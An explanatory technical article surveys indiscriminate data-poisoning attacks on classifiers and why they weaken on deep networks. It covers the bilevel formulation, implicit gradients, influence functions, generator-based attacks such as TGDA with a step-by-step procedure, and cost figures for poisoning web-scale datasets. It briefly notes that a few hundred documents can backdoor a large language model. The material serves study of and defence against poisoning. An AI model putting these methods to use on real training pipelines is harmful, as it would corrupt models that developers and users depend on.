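# Why indiscriminate poisoning struggles against deep networks trained on large datasets

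## What is indiscriminate poisoning, and how is its damage measured?

Data poisoning is an attack in which someone gets corrupted examples into a machine-learning system's training data, so that training on them damages the model. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) dates the first known case to 2006, an attack on software that generated signatures for computer worms. It also records real attempts since then, including millions of emails that attackers sent to try to corrupt Gmail's spam filter. Indiscriminate poisoning, which NIST calls availability poisoning, aims to make a model worse on ordinary inputs in general, until it is of little use.

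### Training a classifier

Most of the research concerns classifiers, models that give each input one label from a fixed list, such as spam or legitimate, or which of ten digits an image shows. A classifier's weights are the numbers that determine how it turns an input into a label. Training starts with arbitrary weights and a large set of labelled examples. A formula called the loss scores each prediction, giving a value near zero when the model is confident in the correct label and a large value when it is confidently wrong. The gradient of the loss gives, for each weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight increased a little. The training program moves every weight a small step against its gradient to lower the loss, and repeats this many times over the whole dataset. Poisoned examples therefore influence the weights through the same process as genuine ones.

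After training, the developer measures test accuracy, the percentage of correct answers on examples not used in training. The error rate is 100% minus the test accuracy.

A linear model multiplies each feature of the input by a weight and adds up the results. Logistic regression and the support vector machine (SVM) are both linear models, but they use different loss functions. A deep network passes the input through many layers of weights and learns its own features. The usual benchmark datasets are small by current standards. MNIST has 60,000 training images of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10 has 50,000 small colour training photographs in ten classes. ResNet-18, an 18-layer image network, classifies about 95% of CIFAR-10's test images correctly when trained on clean data.

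### What the attacker wants

A spam filter makes the clearest example of indiscriminate poisoning. In 2008 Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, attacked SpamBayes, a popular filter that scores each word by how often it turns up in spam and in legitimate mail. Their attack emails contained an entire English dictionary. Users would rightly mark such emails as spam, the filter would retrain on them, and thousands of everyday words would then count as evidence of spam. With 10,000 genuine emails in the training set, 101 attack emails were enough to make the filter useless. (The attack is bigger than the count of messages suggests. By 204 emails, one version of it contained more than six times as many words as all the genuine mail together.)

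Targeted poisoning makes the model err on one or a few inputs chosen by the attacker, without affecting the rest. Nelson and colleagues described a hypothetical contractor who sends a victim spam containing a rival's name, products and staff, so that the victim's spam filter later blocks the rival's real bid. When the attacker knew the target email well, the attack kept it out of the inbox 90% of the time.

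Backdoor poisoning plants a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger. In *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, Khan and Abusaqer (2026) stamped a 3-by-3-pixel white square in the corner of some training images and relabelled them "class 0". Simple classifiers trained on this data put between 96.7% and 100% of test images with the square into class 0. On MNIST images without the square, accuracy stayed within about 1.2 points of normal. For comparison, Khan and Abusaqer also gave random wrong labels to 20% of the MNIST training images, an indiscriminate attack that lowered logistic regression's accuracy by 7 points.

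Indiscriminate poisoning shows up in test accuracy, but the other two kinds can leave it almost unchanged. *Poisoned Acoustics* (2026) reports that changing 48 training labels from "truck" to "car", 0.5% of the labels, made a model classify 95.7% of trucks as cars while overall accuracy stayed at 87.6%. If trucks make up about 3% of the examples, a model that gets every truck wrong loses at most about 3 points of accuracy.

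### What the attacker can touch

An attacker may be able to add examples to the training set, replace some of the existing ones, or alter all of them. Most research on indiscriminate poisoning assumes that the attacker adds examples. Lu, Kamath and Yu (2022) explain why in *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*. Developers scrape much of their data from the web, where anyone can publish a page, but changing the clean examples would normally require breaking into the developer's database.

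That last step is not always so hard. Some web datasets are only lists of links, and each developer downloads the content afresh. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, found that many of the linked domains had expired, so a buyer could serve any image at the old address. For $60 they could have replaced 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M, a list of captioned images, but not the captions. Targeted and backdoor attacks have worked with as little as 0.001% of the data poisoned. Experiments on indiscriminate damage typically poison 3%, which is 300 times the share that $60 would have bought.

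Replacing clean data with poison is also not much stronger than adding poison to it, at least at that scale. Lu, Kamath and Yu (2023), in *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks*, designed gradient canceling, an attack that steers training towards a particular set of damaged weights. In their reply to reviewers, the *ICML 2023 rebuttal* (2023), they tested both methods on MNIST with 3% poison. A small convolutional network, a type built for images, lost 9.55 points when they added the poison to the clean data and 9.62 when they replaced clean images with it. They chose the images to remove at random, though, and an attacker who removed the most informative ones might do more damage.

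Altering every example requires control of the whole dataset. An outsider seldom has that control, but someone who publishes their own photographs does, and may want to make them useless for training.

### Counting the poison

The poison ratio, written ε, is the number of poisoned examples divided by the number of clean ones. The poison share, λ, is the poisoned fraction of the whole mixed set. One follows from the other:

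$$\lambda = \frac{\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon}, \qquad \varepsilon = \frac{\lambda}{1-\lambda}$$

In their CIFAR-10 experiments, Lu and colleagues set aside 30% of the training images for the attacker's calculations, which left 35,000 clean images to poison.

| Poison ratio (ε) | Images added | Mixed set | Poison share (λ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 1,050 | 36,050 | 2.9% |
| 10% | 3,500 | 38,500 | 9.1% |
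| 100% | 35,000 | 70,000 | 50% |

The difference between poison as a percentage of the clean data and poison as a share of the whole training set hardly matters at 3%. It matters at 100%, where half of the images are still genuine, although "100% poison" sounds as if none are. An attacker can't bring the share to 100% by adding images, only by altering every example.

Authors use both conventions, often without saying which. The SpamBayes experiment used 101 attack emails because its 1% is a share, and 101 is 1% of 10,101. Khan and Abusaqer altered images that were already in the set, so their 20% is also a share, equivalent to a ratio of 25%.

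### The attacker's problem in one formula

Let $D_{tr}$ be the clean training set, $D_p$ the poison, $D_v$ some held-out clean data, and $L(D; w)$ the average loss of a model with weights $w$ on a dataset $D$. The attacker wants to solve

$$\max_{D_p}\; L(D_v;\, w^*) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w^* \in \arg\min_{w}\, L(D_{tr} \cup D_p;\, w), \qquad |D_p| = \varepsilon\,|D_{tr}|$$

The constraint describes the developer, who trains on clean and poisoned data together and obtains the weights $w^*$ that best fit the mixture. The maximization describes the attacker, who chooses the poison to make those weights perform as badly as possible on data outside the training set. This is a bilevel problem, with one optimization nested inside another. The attacker can influence the weights only through the poisoned examples the developer trains on.

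Properly scoring a single candidate for $D_p$ requires a full training run. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) point out in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* that nobody can find the best $D_p$ exactly in practice, even when the victim is a linear model, and that step-by-step approximations can be slow. Every published attack relies on some approximation, so a weak result may mean either that the model resists poison or that the approximation was poor.

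Researchers usually assume that the attacker knows a good deal. Koh and colleagues gave theirs access to the clean training data, the training procedure and even the test set, reasoning that a defence should hold up against a well-informed opponent. Lu and colleagues withheld the test set but let the attacker know the model and how the developer would train it. Somebody posting poisoned pages on the web would know less, so the published figures mostly overstate that person's chances of success.

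### Measuring the damage

The basic measure of damage is the accuracy drop, which is test accuracy after training on clean data minus test accuracy after training from scratch on the poisoned set, in percentage points. Dividing the drop by the poison ratio gives the points lost per percent of poison, which roughly measures how much harm each poisoned example does. The growth of the error rate is the error after poisoning divided by the error before. All five results in the table use a 3% poison ratio.

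| Victim and task | Source | Error rate, before → after | Accuracy drop | Points per percent | Error growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear SVM, Enron spam | Koh and colleagues | 3% → 24% | 21 | 7.0 | 8× |
| Linear SVM, IMDB film reviews | Koh and colleagues | 12% → 29% | 17 | 5.7 | 2.4× |
| Convolutional network, MNIST | Lu and colleagues, 2022 | 0.87% → 1.98% | 1.11 | 0.4 | 2.3× |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | Lu and colleagues, 2022 | 5.05% → 10.59% | 5.54 | 1.8 | 2.1× |
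| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10, gradient canceling | Lu and colleagues, 2023 | 5.05% → 18.78% | 13.73 | 4.6 | 3.7× |

The absolute increase in error and the increase relative to the initial error can give different impressions of the damage. The film-review classifier lost 17 points of accuracy and the digit network barely one, yet their error rates grew by nearly the same factor, because the digit network made so few mistakes before the attack. In *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?*, Suya, Zhang and colleagues (2023) use the absolute increase, as most of the field does, but acknowledge that the relative increase might matter more where security is at stake. It would also matter to a company that corrects every misread digit by hand, since doubling the error rate would double that work.

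Points per percent can be meaningfully compared only between results at the same poisoning ratio. The 2022 attack lowered ResNet-18's accuracy by 5.54 points at a ratio of 3%, 6.28 at 10% and 17.21 at 100%, so the loss per percent fell from 1.8 points to 0.17.

Suya and colleagues count an attack as effective if the added error exceeds the poison ratio, ε. This is a low bar, because a model that reproduced its training data faithfully, wrong labels included, would err about as often as the labels did. Mislabeling 3% of the data would therefore add around 3 points of error, even without a clever attack. In a strong attack, each poisoned example causes many errors on clean ones. Learning theorists have shown that for almost any family of models, there is some data on which an attacker who corrupts a given fraction can force an error rate of at least twice that fraction. Those datasets are contrived,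 with all the data sitting at two points. Lu and colleagues wrote in 2022 that they would ideally want a drop in accuracy far larger than ε, and conceded that their own attack fell short. The standard works only for small ratios. At ε = 100% no attack could meet it, since a model cannot lose more than 100 points.

By this standard, some linear models are very fragile. With 3% poison and no defences, Suya and colleagues raised the error of a linear SVM by more than 30 percentage points on the Enron emails and by about 9 when it had to tell dogs from fish, but by less than 4 on some pairs of MNIST digits.

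Deep networks generally hold up far better. When Lu and colleagues added as many mislabelled digits to MNIST as there were genuine ones, their convolutional network lost 0.07 points. Gradient canceling is the main exception. With 3% poison, ResNet-18 lost 13.73 points, which is a serious loss. However, the attack assumes a well-informed attacker, and on MNIST its damage shrank by roughly 40 to 50% when the poison had to stay within the range of values found in clean images.

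Two other results seem to conflict with this robustness. Changes to every training image that are too small for a person to notice can reduce a deep network's accuracy to little better than guessing. About 250 malicious documents can plant a backdoor in a large language model, and that number hardly changes as the rest of the training set grows.

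## Why do attacks that work on simple models break down on deep networks?

To improve a poisoned example, an attacker has to know how a small change to it would alter the trained model. A short formula gives the answer for linear models. Deep networks violate the assumptions behind that formula, and the substitutes that researchers tried between 2017 and 2020 were inaccurate, slow or both.

### The missing derivative

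In the bilevel problem the held-out loss depends on the trained weights $w^*$, and those weights depend on the poison. Write $L_v$ for the held-out loss and $L_{tr}$ for the training loss on the mixed data. For a single poisoned example $x_p$, the chain rule gives

$$\frac{dL_v}{dx_p} = \frac{\partial L_v}{\partial w^*}\;\frac{dw^*}{dx_p}$$

Training software routinely computes the gradient of the held-out loss, $\partial L_v/\partial w^*$. It is harder to compute $dw^*/dx_p$, which measures how the trained weights change when the poisoned example changes.

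The attacker has to account for how the poison changes the trained weights. Suppose the attacker instead alternates between an ordinary training step on the weights and a step that changes the poison to raise the held-out loss, with the weights held fixed. The held-out loss depends only on clean images and the current weights, so its derivative with respect to the poison $x_p$ is zero and the poison never changes. Lu and colleagues give this as the reason plain gradient ascent fails.

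When the model has finished training, there is a way to get the missing term. At a minimum the gradient of the training loss is zero. If $x_p$ moves a little, the weights have to move too, by just enough to keep that gradient at zero. Differentiating the condition with respect to $x_p$ gives

$$\frac{\partial^2 L_{tr}}{\partial w\,\partial x_p} + H\,\frac{dw^*}{dx_p} = 0, \qquad H = \frac{\partial^2 L_{tr}}{\partial w^2}$$

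The mixed second derivative measures how hard a change in the poison pushes on the weights. $H$, the Hessian, is the curvature of the training loss, or how quickly the gradient grows as the weights leave the minimum. Solving for $dw^*/dx_p$ and substituting it into the chain rule gives the implicit gradient:

$$\frac{dL_v}{dx_p} = -\,\left(\nabla_w L_v\right)^{\top} H^{-1}\,\frac{\partial^2 L_{tr}}{\partial w\,\partial x_p}$$

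For example, suppose a model has one weight, $w$, and the clean data contribute $\frac{h}{2}(w-2)^2$ to the training loss, so that without poison the weight would settle at 2. A poisoned example with feature value $x$ adds $0.03\,x\,w$ to the loss. Training then stops where $h(w-2) + 0.03x = 0$, so the final weight is $w^* = 2 - 0.03x/h$. With a curvature of $h=1$, raising $x$ from 1 to 2 lowers the weight from 1.97 to 1.94. The formula gives the same slope of $-0.03$, since the mixed derivative is 0.03 and the Hessian is 1. If the held-out loss rises by 0.5 for every unit that $w$ falls, then each unit of $x$ adds 0.015 to it, so the attacker should increase $x$.

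| Curvature $h$ | Shift in the weight per unit of $x$ | Change in held-out loss per unit of $x$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.03 | +0.015 |
| 0.1 | −0.3 | +0.15 |
| 0.01 | −3 | +1.5 |
| 0 | undefined | undefined |
| −0.1 | +0.3 | −0.15 |

In this example, low curvature helps the attacker because the weight moves further, by three units at $h = 0.01$, and the prediction is exact because the loss is a parabola. The loss of a real network resembles a parabola only close to $w^*$, so a predicted move of three units may land far outside that region. At zero curvature the formula divides by zero. At negative curvature $w^*$ is not a minimum, so the sign flips and the attacker pushes the poison the wrong way.

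The usual fix is damping, which adds a small number to the curvature before dividing. In a perfectly flat direction, damping of 0.01 gives a shift of −3 and damping of 0.001 gives −30, so the size of the calculated shift depends on the damping the attacker chooses.

The Hessian is also too large to write out. It has a row and a column for every weight, which comes to more than 100 trillion entries for ResNet-18's roughly 11 million weights. Attackers instead approximate its effect with an iterative solver, which adds some further error.

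Statisticians have long used the influence function, a close relative of this formula with the same inverse Hessian, to estimate how a model would change if one training example counted slightly more or less. We can check the estimate by deleting the example and retraining, which makes influence functions a good way to test how accurate this kind of estimate is on networks.

### Where the assumptions fail

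The derivation tracks how one minimum moves as the training data changes. Logistic regression with a penalty on large weights has only one minimum, so retraining always returns to it. An overparameterized network has many sets of weights that fit the training data equally well, and the one that training reaches depends on the starting point, as Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022) explain in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* The formula describes what happens near the weights of the attacker's own copy of the model, but a developer who trains from scratch may reach weights far from those.

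When a loss has many solutions, its Hessian usually has no inverse, because the loss is flat along the directions that connect them. Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, showed how this affects influence estimates on a network with five hidden units, trained on measurements of 150 iris flowers. When they trained it with weight decay, a penalty that adds curvature in every direction, the estimates ranked the training examples nearly the same way as actual retraining, with a correlation of 0.97. Without weight decay, the Hessian had no inverse, so they had to add damping of 0.001 to compute the estimates, and the correlation fell to 0.508.

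Developers also tend to stop training before the gradient reaches zero, to save computing time or prevent overfitting, so the equation at the start of the derivation doesn't hold. Further training would move the weights even if the data stayed the same, and the formula has no term for that movement. Bae and colleagues found that in a small language model trained for ten passes over its data, incomplete training was the largest source of disagreement between influence estimates and retraining.

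Finally, the data alone do not determine $w^*$. Developers start from random weights and shuffle the examples, so the same dataset produces a different network each time. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) argues that influence should describe the whole spread of possible models. In one small regression task, removing one training example barely changed the average prediction but made predictions vary much more from run to run. *f-INE* (2025) reports that influence scores change when only the shuffling does. In one case, the same example scored high when it came early in training and much lower when it came late. An attacker who tunes poison against a single run risks fitting it to that run's random starting weights and example order.

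### The dispute over influence functions

Basu and colleagues concluded that influence estimates are fairly accurate for shallow networks and often wrong for deeper ones. On the iris data, widening the hidden layer from 8 to 50 units lowered the correlation between the estimates and the results of retraining from 0.82 to 0.56. On ImageNet, a dataset of over a million photographs, even the retraining results used for comparison were noisy.

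In one of two replies, Bae and colleagues accepted the mismatch but argued that influence functions estimate a different quantity from the one people had in mind. They defined a substitute, the proximal Bregman response function. It measures the effect of removing an example when starting from the trained weights, with penalties for moving away from those weights and for changing the network's other predictions. Across five networks trained on MNIST, influence estimates had correlations of −0.55 to 0.45 with retraining from scratch and 0.81 to 0.99 with the substitute.

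Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, blamed the usual test of influence functions. To save time, researchers often continue training from the finished weights instead of starting again, which can move the network out of the minimum it had reached. Over 50 repetitions on the iris data, they found no significant effect of network size, contrary to Basu and colleagues. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, though, they also saw the accuracy of influence estimates fall sharply as the networks grew.

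Bae and colleagues list poisoning among the uses that their reinterpretation preserves, which seems right for an attacker who wants to shift one prediction and leave the rest of the model unchanged. It helps much less with indiscriminate poisoning. That attacker needs to know what training from scratch will produce, and wants predictions to change everywhere, which the substitute quantity penalizes. The estimate is also a linear approximation, and its error rose sharply when Bae and colleagues removed more of the training set. A 3% poison ratio is a large change by that measure. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, still describes the original form as performing poorly in practice.

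### Attacks that solve for the optimum

The attacks on linear models rely on the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) conditions, the equations that hold at an optimum. PoisonSVM, from 2012, differentiates them to get the implicit gradient for a support vector machine. Its published tests used 100 training images of the digits 1 and 7.

Koh and colleagues devised a KKT attack that needs no inverse Hessian. The attacker first picks a set of damaged weights, then searches for poison that makes the total training gradient zero at those weights. For a linear model with a convex loss, a zero gradient guarantees that training ends there, because the loss has no false minima. But a deep network's loss has a zero gradient at many points that training never reaches.

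The attacker also needs damaged weights to steer the model toward, and Koh and colleagues got theirs by training on many flipped labels. This doesn't work on neural networks, which lost almost no accuracy on MNIST even when half of the training images were mislabelled.

### Differentiating through training

Another approach, unrolled differentiation, differentiates through the training steps instead of the optimum. Each step, $w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta\,\nabla_w L_{tr}(w_t)$ with step size $\eta$, is a formula that contains the poison, so an attacker can apply the chain rule backwards through all of them. This requires neither a unique minimum nor an invertible Hessian. Mlodozeniec and colleagues proved, without assuming that the loss is convex, that influence functions approximate unrolled differentiation when training runs for long enough. They also note that unrolling tends to be more accurate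 in experiments.

Directly unrolling the training of a deep network takes too much memory, because the backward pass needs every intermediate state of the network. Even for MNIST, this would take terabytes of storage. *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization* (Muñoz-González and Wongrassamee, 2017) avoids the problem by running training in reverse, recomputing earlier weights from later ones. To save time, the attack also covers only a limited number of training steps, so it misses the poison's effects during the rest of training. Its published MNIST tests used 1,000 training images, so they give little evidence of how much damage the attack would do on the full dataset.

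Lu and colleagues ran the older attacks at full size, with 42,000 clean MNIST images and a poison ratio of 3%. Each cell gives the accuracy drop in percentage points and the time the attack took. A negative drop means the poisoned model was more accurate than the clean one.

| Attack | Logistic regression | Three-layer network | Convolutional network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flipped labels | 1.52 (no computation) | 0.05 (no computation) | 0.01 (no computation) |
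| Min-max | 2.55 (0.7 hours) | −0.03 (13 hours) | −0.42 (63 hours) |
| Improved min-max | 2.79 (19 hours) | 0.22 (73 hours) | 0.06 (246 hours) |
| Back-gradient | 2.53 (27 hours) | 0.37 (239 hours) | 0.09 (2,153 hours) |

(The drops are as Lu and colleagues list them. Going by the accuracies they report, the last two figures for the convolutional network should each be 0.02 higher.)

Back-gradient took almost 90 days against the convolutional network and caused about nine extra errors per 10,000 test images. It was slow largely because it optimizes poisoned images one at a time. A 3% ratio required 1,260 of them at about 1.7 hours each, and the time grows with the number of images. Optimizing each image separately also makes them less effective together than they might be. Lu and colleagues' own attack, which trains a second network to produce all the poison together, took 75 hours on the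 same convolutional network. They did not run back-gradient on CIFAR-10 because it would have required too much computation.

### Changing the objective

The min-max attack avoids the missing derivative by having the attacker maximize the loss on the mixed training set instead of the held-out loss. The developer minimizes this same training loss, so the game is zero-sum. Because the poison now appears directly in the attacker's objective, the gradient is no longer zero.

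The attacker can do well on this objective without harming the model, for example by making poisoned images that are very hard to fit while the loss on clean images stays low. A linear model is so inflexible that fitting hard examples shifts its one decision boundary for all other inputs, which would explain the 2.55-point drop for logistic regression. The convolutional network's accuracy rose from 99.13% to 99.55%, which removed almost half of its errors.

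Lu and colleagues also put the zero-sum objective into their own attack and left the rest unchanged. Its damage to logistic regression fell from 2.79 points to 0.02, so the choice of objective matters a great deal even for a simple model. (The corresponding figures for the two networks are identical to those in the min-max row, so they may come from the same runs.)

The improved version also requires the poison to have a low loss at a chosen set of damaged weights. It did as well as any attack in the table on logistic regression, but against networks it faces the same shortage of damaged weights as the KKT attack.

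### Borrowing from targeted attacks

Approximations have worked better for attackers who want a single wrong answer. *Witches' Brew* (Geiping et al., 2020) treated the network as fixed and chose poison whose training gradient pointed in the same direction as the gradient that would produce the desired mistake. It was the first method to cause targeted errors in modern networks trained from scratch on the full ImageNet dataset.

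MetaPoison, also from 2020, unrolls two training steps and averages the result over 24 networks, which makes the poison less dependent on any single run. Lu and colleagues adapted it to indiscriminate poisoning of CIFAR-10 at a 3% ratio. ResNet-18 lost 2.05 points of accuracy after a 108-hour attack, compared with 0.16 from flipping labels. A small convolutional network lost 1.13 points after 35 hours (1.30 going by the listed accuracies). These losses were larger than any older attack caused on the MNIST networks, though CIFAR-10 also seems easier to poison. Differentiating through two steps takes little compute, but it is hard to predict from two steps where training will end after a hundred passes over the data.

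### Was there anything to find?

These results show that the optimization is hard, but a failed search can't establish the much stronger claim that no small set of poisoned examples can seriously damage a deep network. Later work with better search methods is evidence against that claim, at least on small datasets.

The best evidence comes from *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (2025), in which Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues computed exact gradients through the entire training run. Their algorithm stores a few checkpoints and reruns training from the nearest one to recover the states in between, so storage grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. For ordinary training, the gradients were often infinite and generally useless. They therefore changed the network so that its final weights would respond more smoothly to the data. Among other changes, they replaced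 max pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small patch of the image, with averaging, and they scaled down the last layer's output tenfold.

Engstrom and colleagues let an attacker replace 1,000 of 40,000 CIFAR-10 images, or 2.5%, and adjust both the pixels and the labels. At each step of the attack, they trained a new model from random weights on reshuffled data, so the poison could not be tuned to a single training run. Test accuracy fell from 92% to 78%, below the 83% that a single-layer network reaches when trained on clean data. Gradient canceling lowered accuracy by less than 1 point here, compared with 13.73 points for ResNet-18 in its own paper. Engstrom and colleagues attribute the difference to their requirement that the poison consist of valid images.

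The same 1,000 poison images also cut the accuracy of an ordinary network, trained without the smoothing changes, from 92.8% to 82.6%. Attackers couldn't get useful gradients from that network, but images that could seriously harm it still existed. The weak results of older attacks on CIFAR-10 therefore probably came at least partly from poor searching. However, the attacker knew the training data and procedure, and each run lasted only 12 passes over a small dataset, so the result doesn't carry over directly to large models.

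*Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning* (Bouaziz, El-Mhamdi and Usunier, 2024) describes a far more damaging attack, in which the attacker sees the current weights at every training step and adds fresh poison each time. The attacker works out which gradient would do the most harm and searches for an image that produces a similar one. With as little as 1% poison, a CIFAR-10 network did no better than guessing. So valid images can push a network in very harmful directions, even though a CIFAR-10 image has only 3,072 adjustable numbers, far fewer than the network has weights. Someone who posts images on the web once and never sees the weights cannot adapt the poison this way.

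An early result from Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026), *Let the Neurons Die*, avoids the bilevel problem in another way. It exploits a weakness of the common ReLU unit, which outputs zero and stops learning whenever its input is negative. They first arranged a network's weights so that many units would go silent, then made images whose gradients matched those of training in that state. Adding 200 such images to MNIST's 60,000, a ratio of 0.33%, left a small network at 86–88% accuracy after five passes over the data in most conditions, against 96% with clean data. The developer's network started from its own random weights and trained on shuffled data.

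However, each condition was run only once, and some of the networks recovered within the five training passes. One of these had received 2,000 poisoned images spread over all ten digits, ten times the usual number. Longer training might have let the others recover too.

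## What happens when a neural network is trained to generate the poison?

Back-gradient optimizes poisoned images one at a time, so the computation it needs grows with the number of images. An attacker can instead optimize only the weights of a generator, a neural network that outputs poisoned images. The number of weights is the same whether the generator produces a hundred images or forty thousand.

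### Early generators

*Generative Poisoning Attack Method Against Neural Networks* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2017) compared a generator with a brute-force method that slightly changed each pixel of a poisoned image in turn and measured the effect on the target model's loss on clean images. The brute-force method takes 784 measurements to update an MNIST digit once and 3,072 to update a CIFAR-10 photograph. The generator was an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it. In each round, the target model trained on the generator's latest output, which carried a wrong label. The attacker then measured the target's loss on a group of clean images and updated the generator using the target's gradients and a reward based on how much the loss had risen since the previous round.

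On CIFAR-10, with a group of 1,000 clean images, the generator took 14 seconds per poisoned image and brute force took 3,448, about 239 times as long. (The gain depended on the size of the group. On MNIST with ten clean images, the two methods took 3.8 and 4.2 seconds.)

Yang and colleagues injected poisoned images one at a time into networks that had already finished training. Accuracy fell from 96.82% to 16.59% on a small MNIST network and from 71.20% to 20.74% on a CIFAR-10 network. In this setting, even a single unoptimized mislabelled digit cut accuracy to about 70%, whereas Lu and colleagues' convolutional network, trained from scratch, lost almost no accuracy to thousands of mislabelled digits. The 2017 figures therefore measure how far a few bad updates can push a finished model, and are very little evidence about poison mixed in with thousands of genuine images. Yang and colleagues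 themselves expected that regular retraining on a larger scale could weaken the attack.

Alternating updates between the target and the generator can also be unstable. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025), a survey, describes a later variant that adds "pseudo-updates" to the generator's training to fix this.

Muñoz-González, Pfitzner and colleagues (2019), in *Poisoning Attacks with Generative Adversarial Nets*, added a third network. Their system, pGAN, trains a generator $G$, a classifier $C$ that stands in for the victim, and a discriminator $D$ that estimates whether an image is genuine or generated. The three networks play the game

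$$\min_{G}\;\max_{D,\,C}\;\; \alpha\,V(D,G)\;-\;(1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{mix}}(C,G)$$

Here $V$ measures how well the discriminator separates genuine images from generated ones, and $L_{\text{mix}}$ is the classifier's training loss on the mixture of clean and poisoned data. The classifier lowers that loss and the generator raises it. A larger $\alpha$ makes the poison look more genuine and usually makes it less harmful.

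This is the same zero-sum objective that failed in the min-max attack. The discriminator probably helps by limiting where the poison can go. In a toy problem with two overlapping classes, a moderate $\alpha$ moved the poison into the overlap, where it interferes with the boundary between the classes. With $\alpha = 0$, the poison landed far from the overlap and from the genuine points of its class.

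The main test used pairs of similar classes and only 1,000 training images. When poison labelled "5" made up 40% of the training set, the error in telling 3s from 5s rose from 2.5% to just over 12%, even with an outlier filter in place. At that share, the amount of poison equals 67% of the clean data, so each 1% added about 0.14 points of error. When Muñoz-González and colleagues held the poison share at 20% and raised the number of training images from 1,000 to 10,000, the gap between the clean and poisoned classifiers narrowed.

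pGAN did better at producing one particular confusion. On all ten digits, with 10,000 training images and up to 4% poison, the proportion of 3s that the network read as 5s went from 1.1% to 13.1%, while the overall error rose only slightly.

### Poisoning as a game with a leader

Lu and colleagues' 2022 attack, Total Gradient Descent Ascent (TGDA), treats poisoning as a Stackelberg game, an economic model in which one firm commits to a move and another responds. The attacker leads by committing to a set of poisoned images, and the developer follows by training the best model for the mixture of clean and poisoned images. The attacker does well by working out the developer's response in advance, which is the same bilevel problem.

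The attack runs as follows.

1. The attacker trains the generator as an autoencoder until it reproduces clean images, and trains a copy of the developer's model on the clean data.
2. The attacker feeds some of the clean images, together with their labels, into the generator. The outputs keep their original labels and become the poison.
3. The attacker updates the generator once, in the direction that raises the copy's loss on held-out clean images.
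4. The attacker trains the copy for 20 ordinary steps on the clean and poisoned data together, then returns to step 2. The whole attack lasts 200 passes over the data.
5. To measure the damage, a new network trains from scratch on the clean data plus the final poison, with the same settings as the clean baseline.

The difficult calculation is in step 3, where the attacker needs the implicit gradient from the previous section, but with respect to the generator's weights, $\theta$, instead of a single poisoned image. This is the "total" gradient in the attack's name, because it includes the poison's effect on the copy's weights.

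The attacker can compute this without writing out or inverting the Hessian, $H$. The attacker solves $Hv = \nabla_w L_v$ for the vector $v$ using the conjugate gradient method, which starts from a guess for $v$ and improves it by repeatedly multiplying vectors by $H$. Each product $Hv$ is the gradient of the number $v^{\top}\nabla_w L_{tr}$ with respect to $w$, so it takes only a few times as much computation as an ordinary training gradient. When $v$ is accurate enough, the attacker differentiates $v^{\top}\nabla_w L_{tr}$ with respect to $\theta$ and flips the sign. In the one-weight example with a curvature of 1, the held-out gradient is −0.5, so $v$ is −0.5. Multiplying by the mixed derivative of 0.03 and flipping the sign gives 0.015, as before.

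The assumptions behind the implicit gradient still fail for a deep network. The 20 training steps between updates bring the copy closer to a minimum but don't guarantee that it reaches one.

### What TGDA achieved

All the results below use a 3% poison ratio.

| Victim | Accuracy, before → after | Accuracy drop | Points per percent | Error growth | Attack time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, MNIST | 92.35% → 89.56% | 2.79 | 0.93 | 1.4× | 1.1 hours |
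| Three-layer network, MNIST | 98.04% → 96.54% | 1.50 | 0.50 | 1.8× | 15 hours |
| Convolutional network, MNIST | 99.13% → 98.02% | 1.11 | 0.37 | 2.3× | 75 hours |
| Convolutional network, CIFAR-10 | 69.44% → 65.15% | 4.29 | 1.43 | 1.1× | 42 hours |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 94.95% → 89.41% | 5.54 | 1.85 | 2.1× | 162 hours |

Lu and colleagues repeated each attack three times, and the drops varied by less than 0.1 points.

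TGDA clearly improved on older attacks against neural networks. The best older attack lowered the MNIST convolutional network's accuracy by 0.09 points, and TGDA lowered it by about twelve times as much. On ResNet-18, TGDA did 2.7 times as much damage as MetaPoison. On logistic regression it only matched the improved min-max attack, but it took about an hour instead of 19.

The damage is modest in absolute terms. Suya and colleagues consider an attack effective if the drop in accuracy exceeds the poison ratio. None of the MNIST drops meets that standard, and both CIFAR-10 drops meet it only narrowly.

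Attacking ResNet-18 directly required too much computation. Lu and colleagues divided the data into eight parts and ran TGDA separately on each, with one GPU per part, so each run used about 4,400 clean images. The 162 hours therefore amount to roughly 1,300 GPU-hours.

### Which parts of the attack matter

Lu and colleagues tested the design on MNIST, at the same 3% ratio, by changing one part at a time. The table shows the accuracy drops in percentage points. They varied the number of steps for only two of the three models.

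| Version of the attack | Logistic regression | Three-layer network | Convolutional network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard: 1 attacker step, 20 developer steps | 2.79 | 1.50 | 1.11 |
| Developer moves first | 2.56 | 1.06 | 0.47 |
| Zero-sum objective | 0.02 | −0.03 | −0.42 |
| Generator not pretrained | 0.26 | 0.57 | 0.41 |
| Copy reset to its clean weights each round | 2.41 | 1.27 | 0.80 |
| 1 attacker step, no developer steps | 0.05 | 0.02 | – |
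| 1 attacker step, 1 developer step | 2.38 | 1.01 | – |
| 20 attacker steps, 1 developer step | 3.06 | 1.71 | – |
| 20 attacker steps, 20 developer steps | 2.57 | 1.19 | – |

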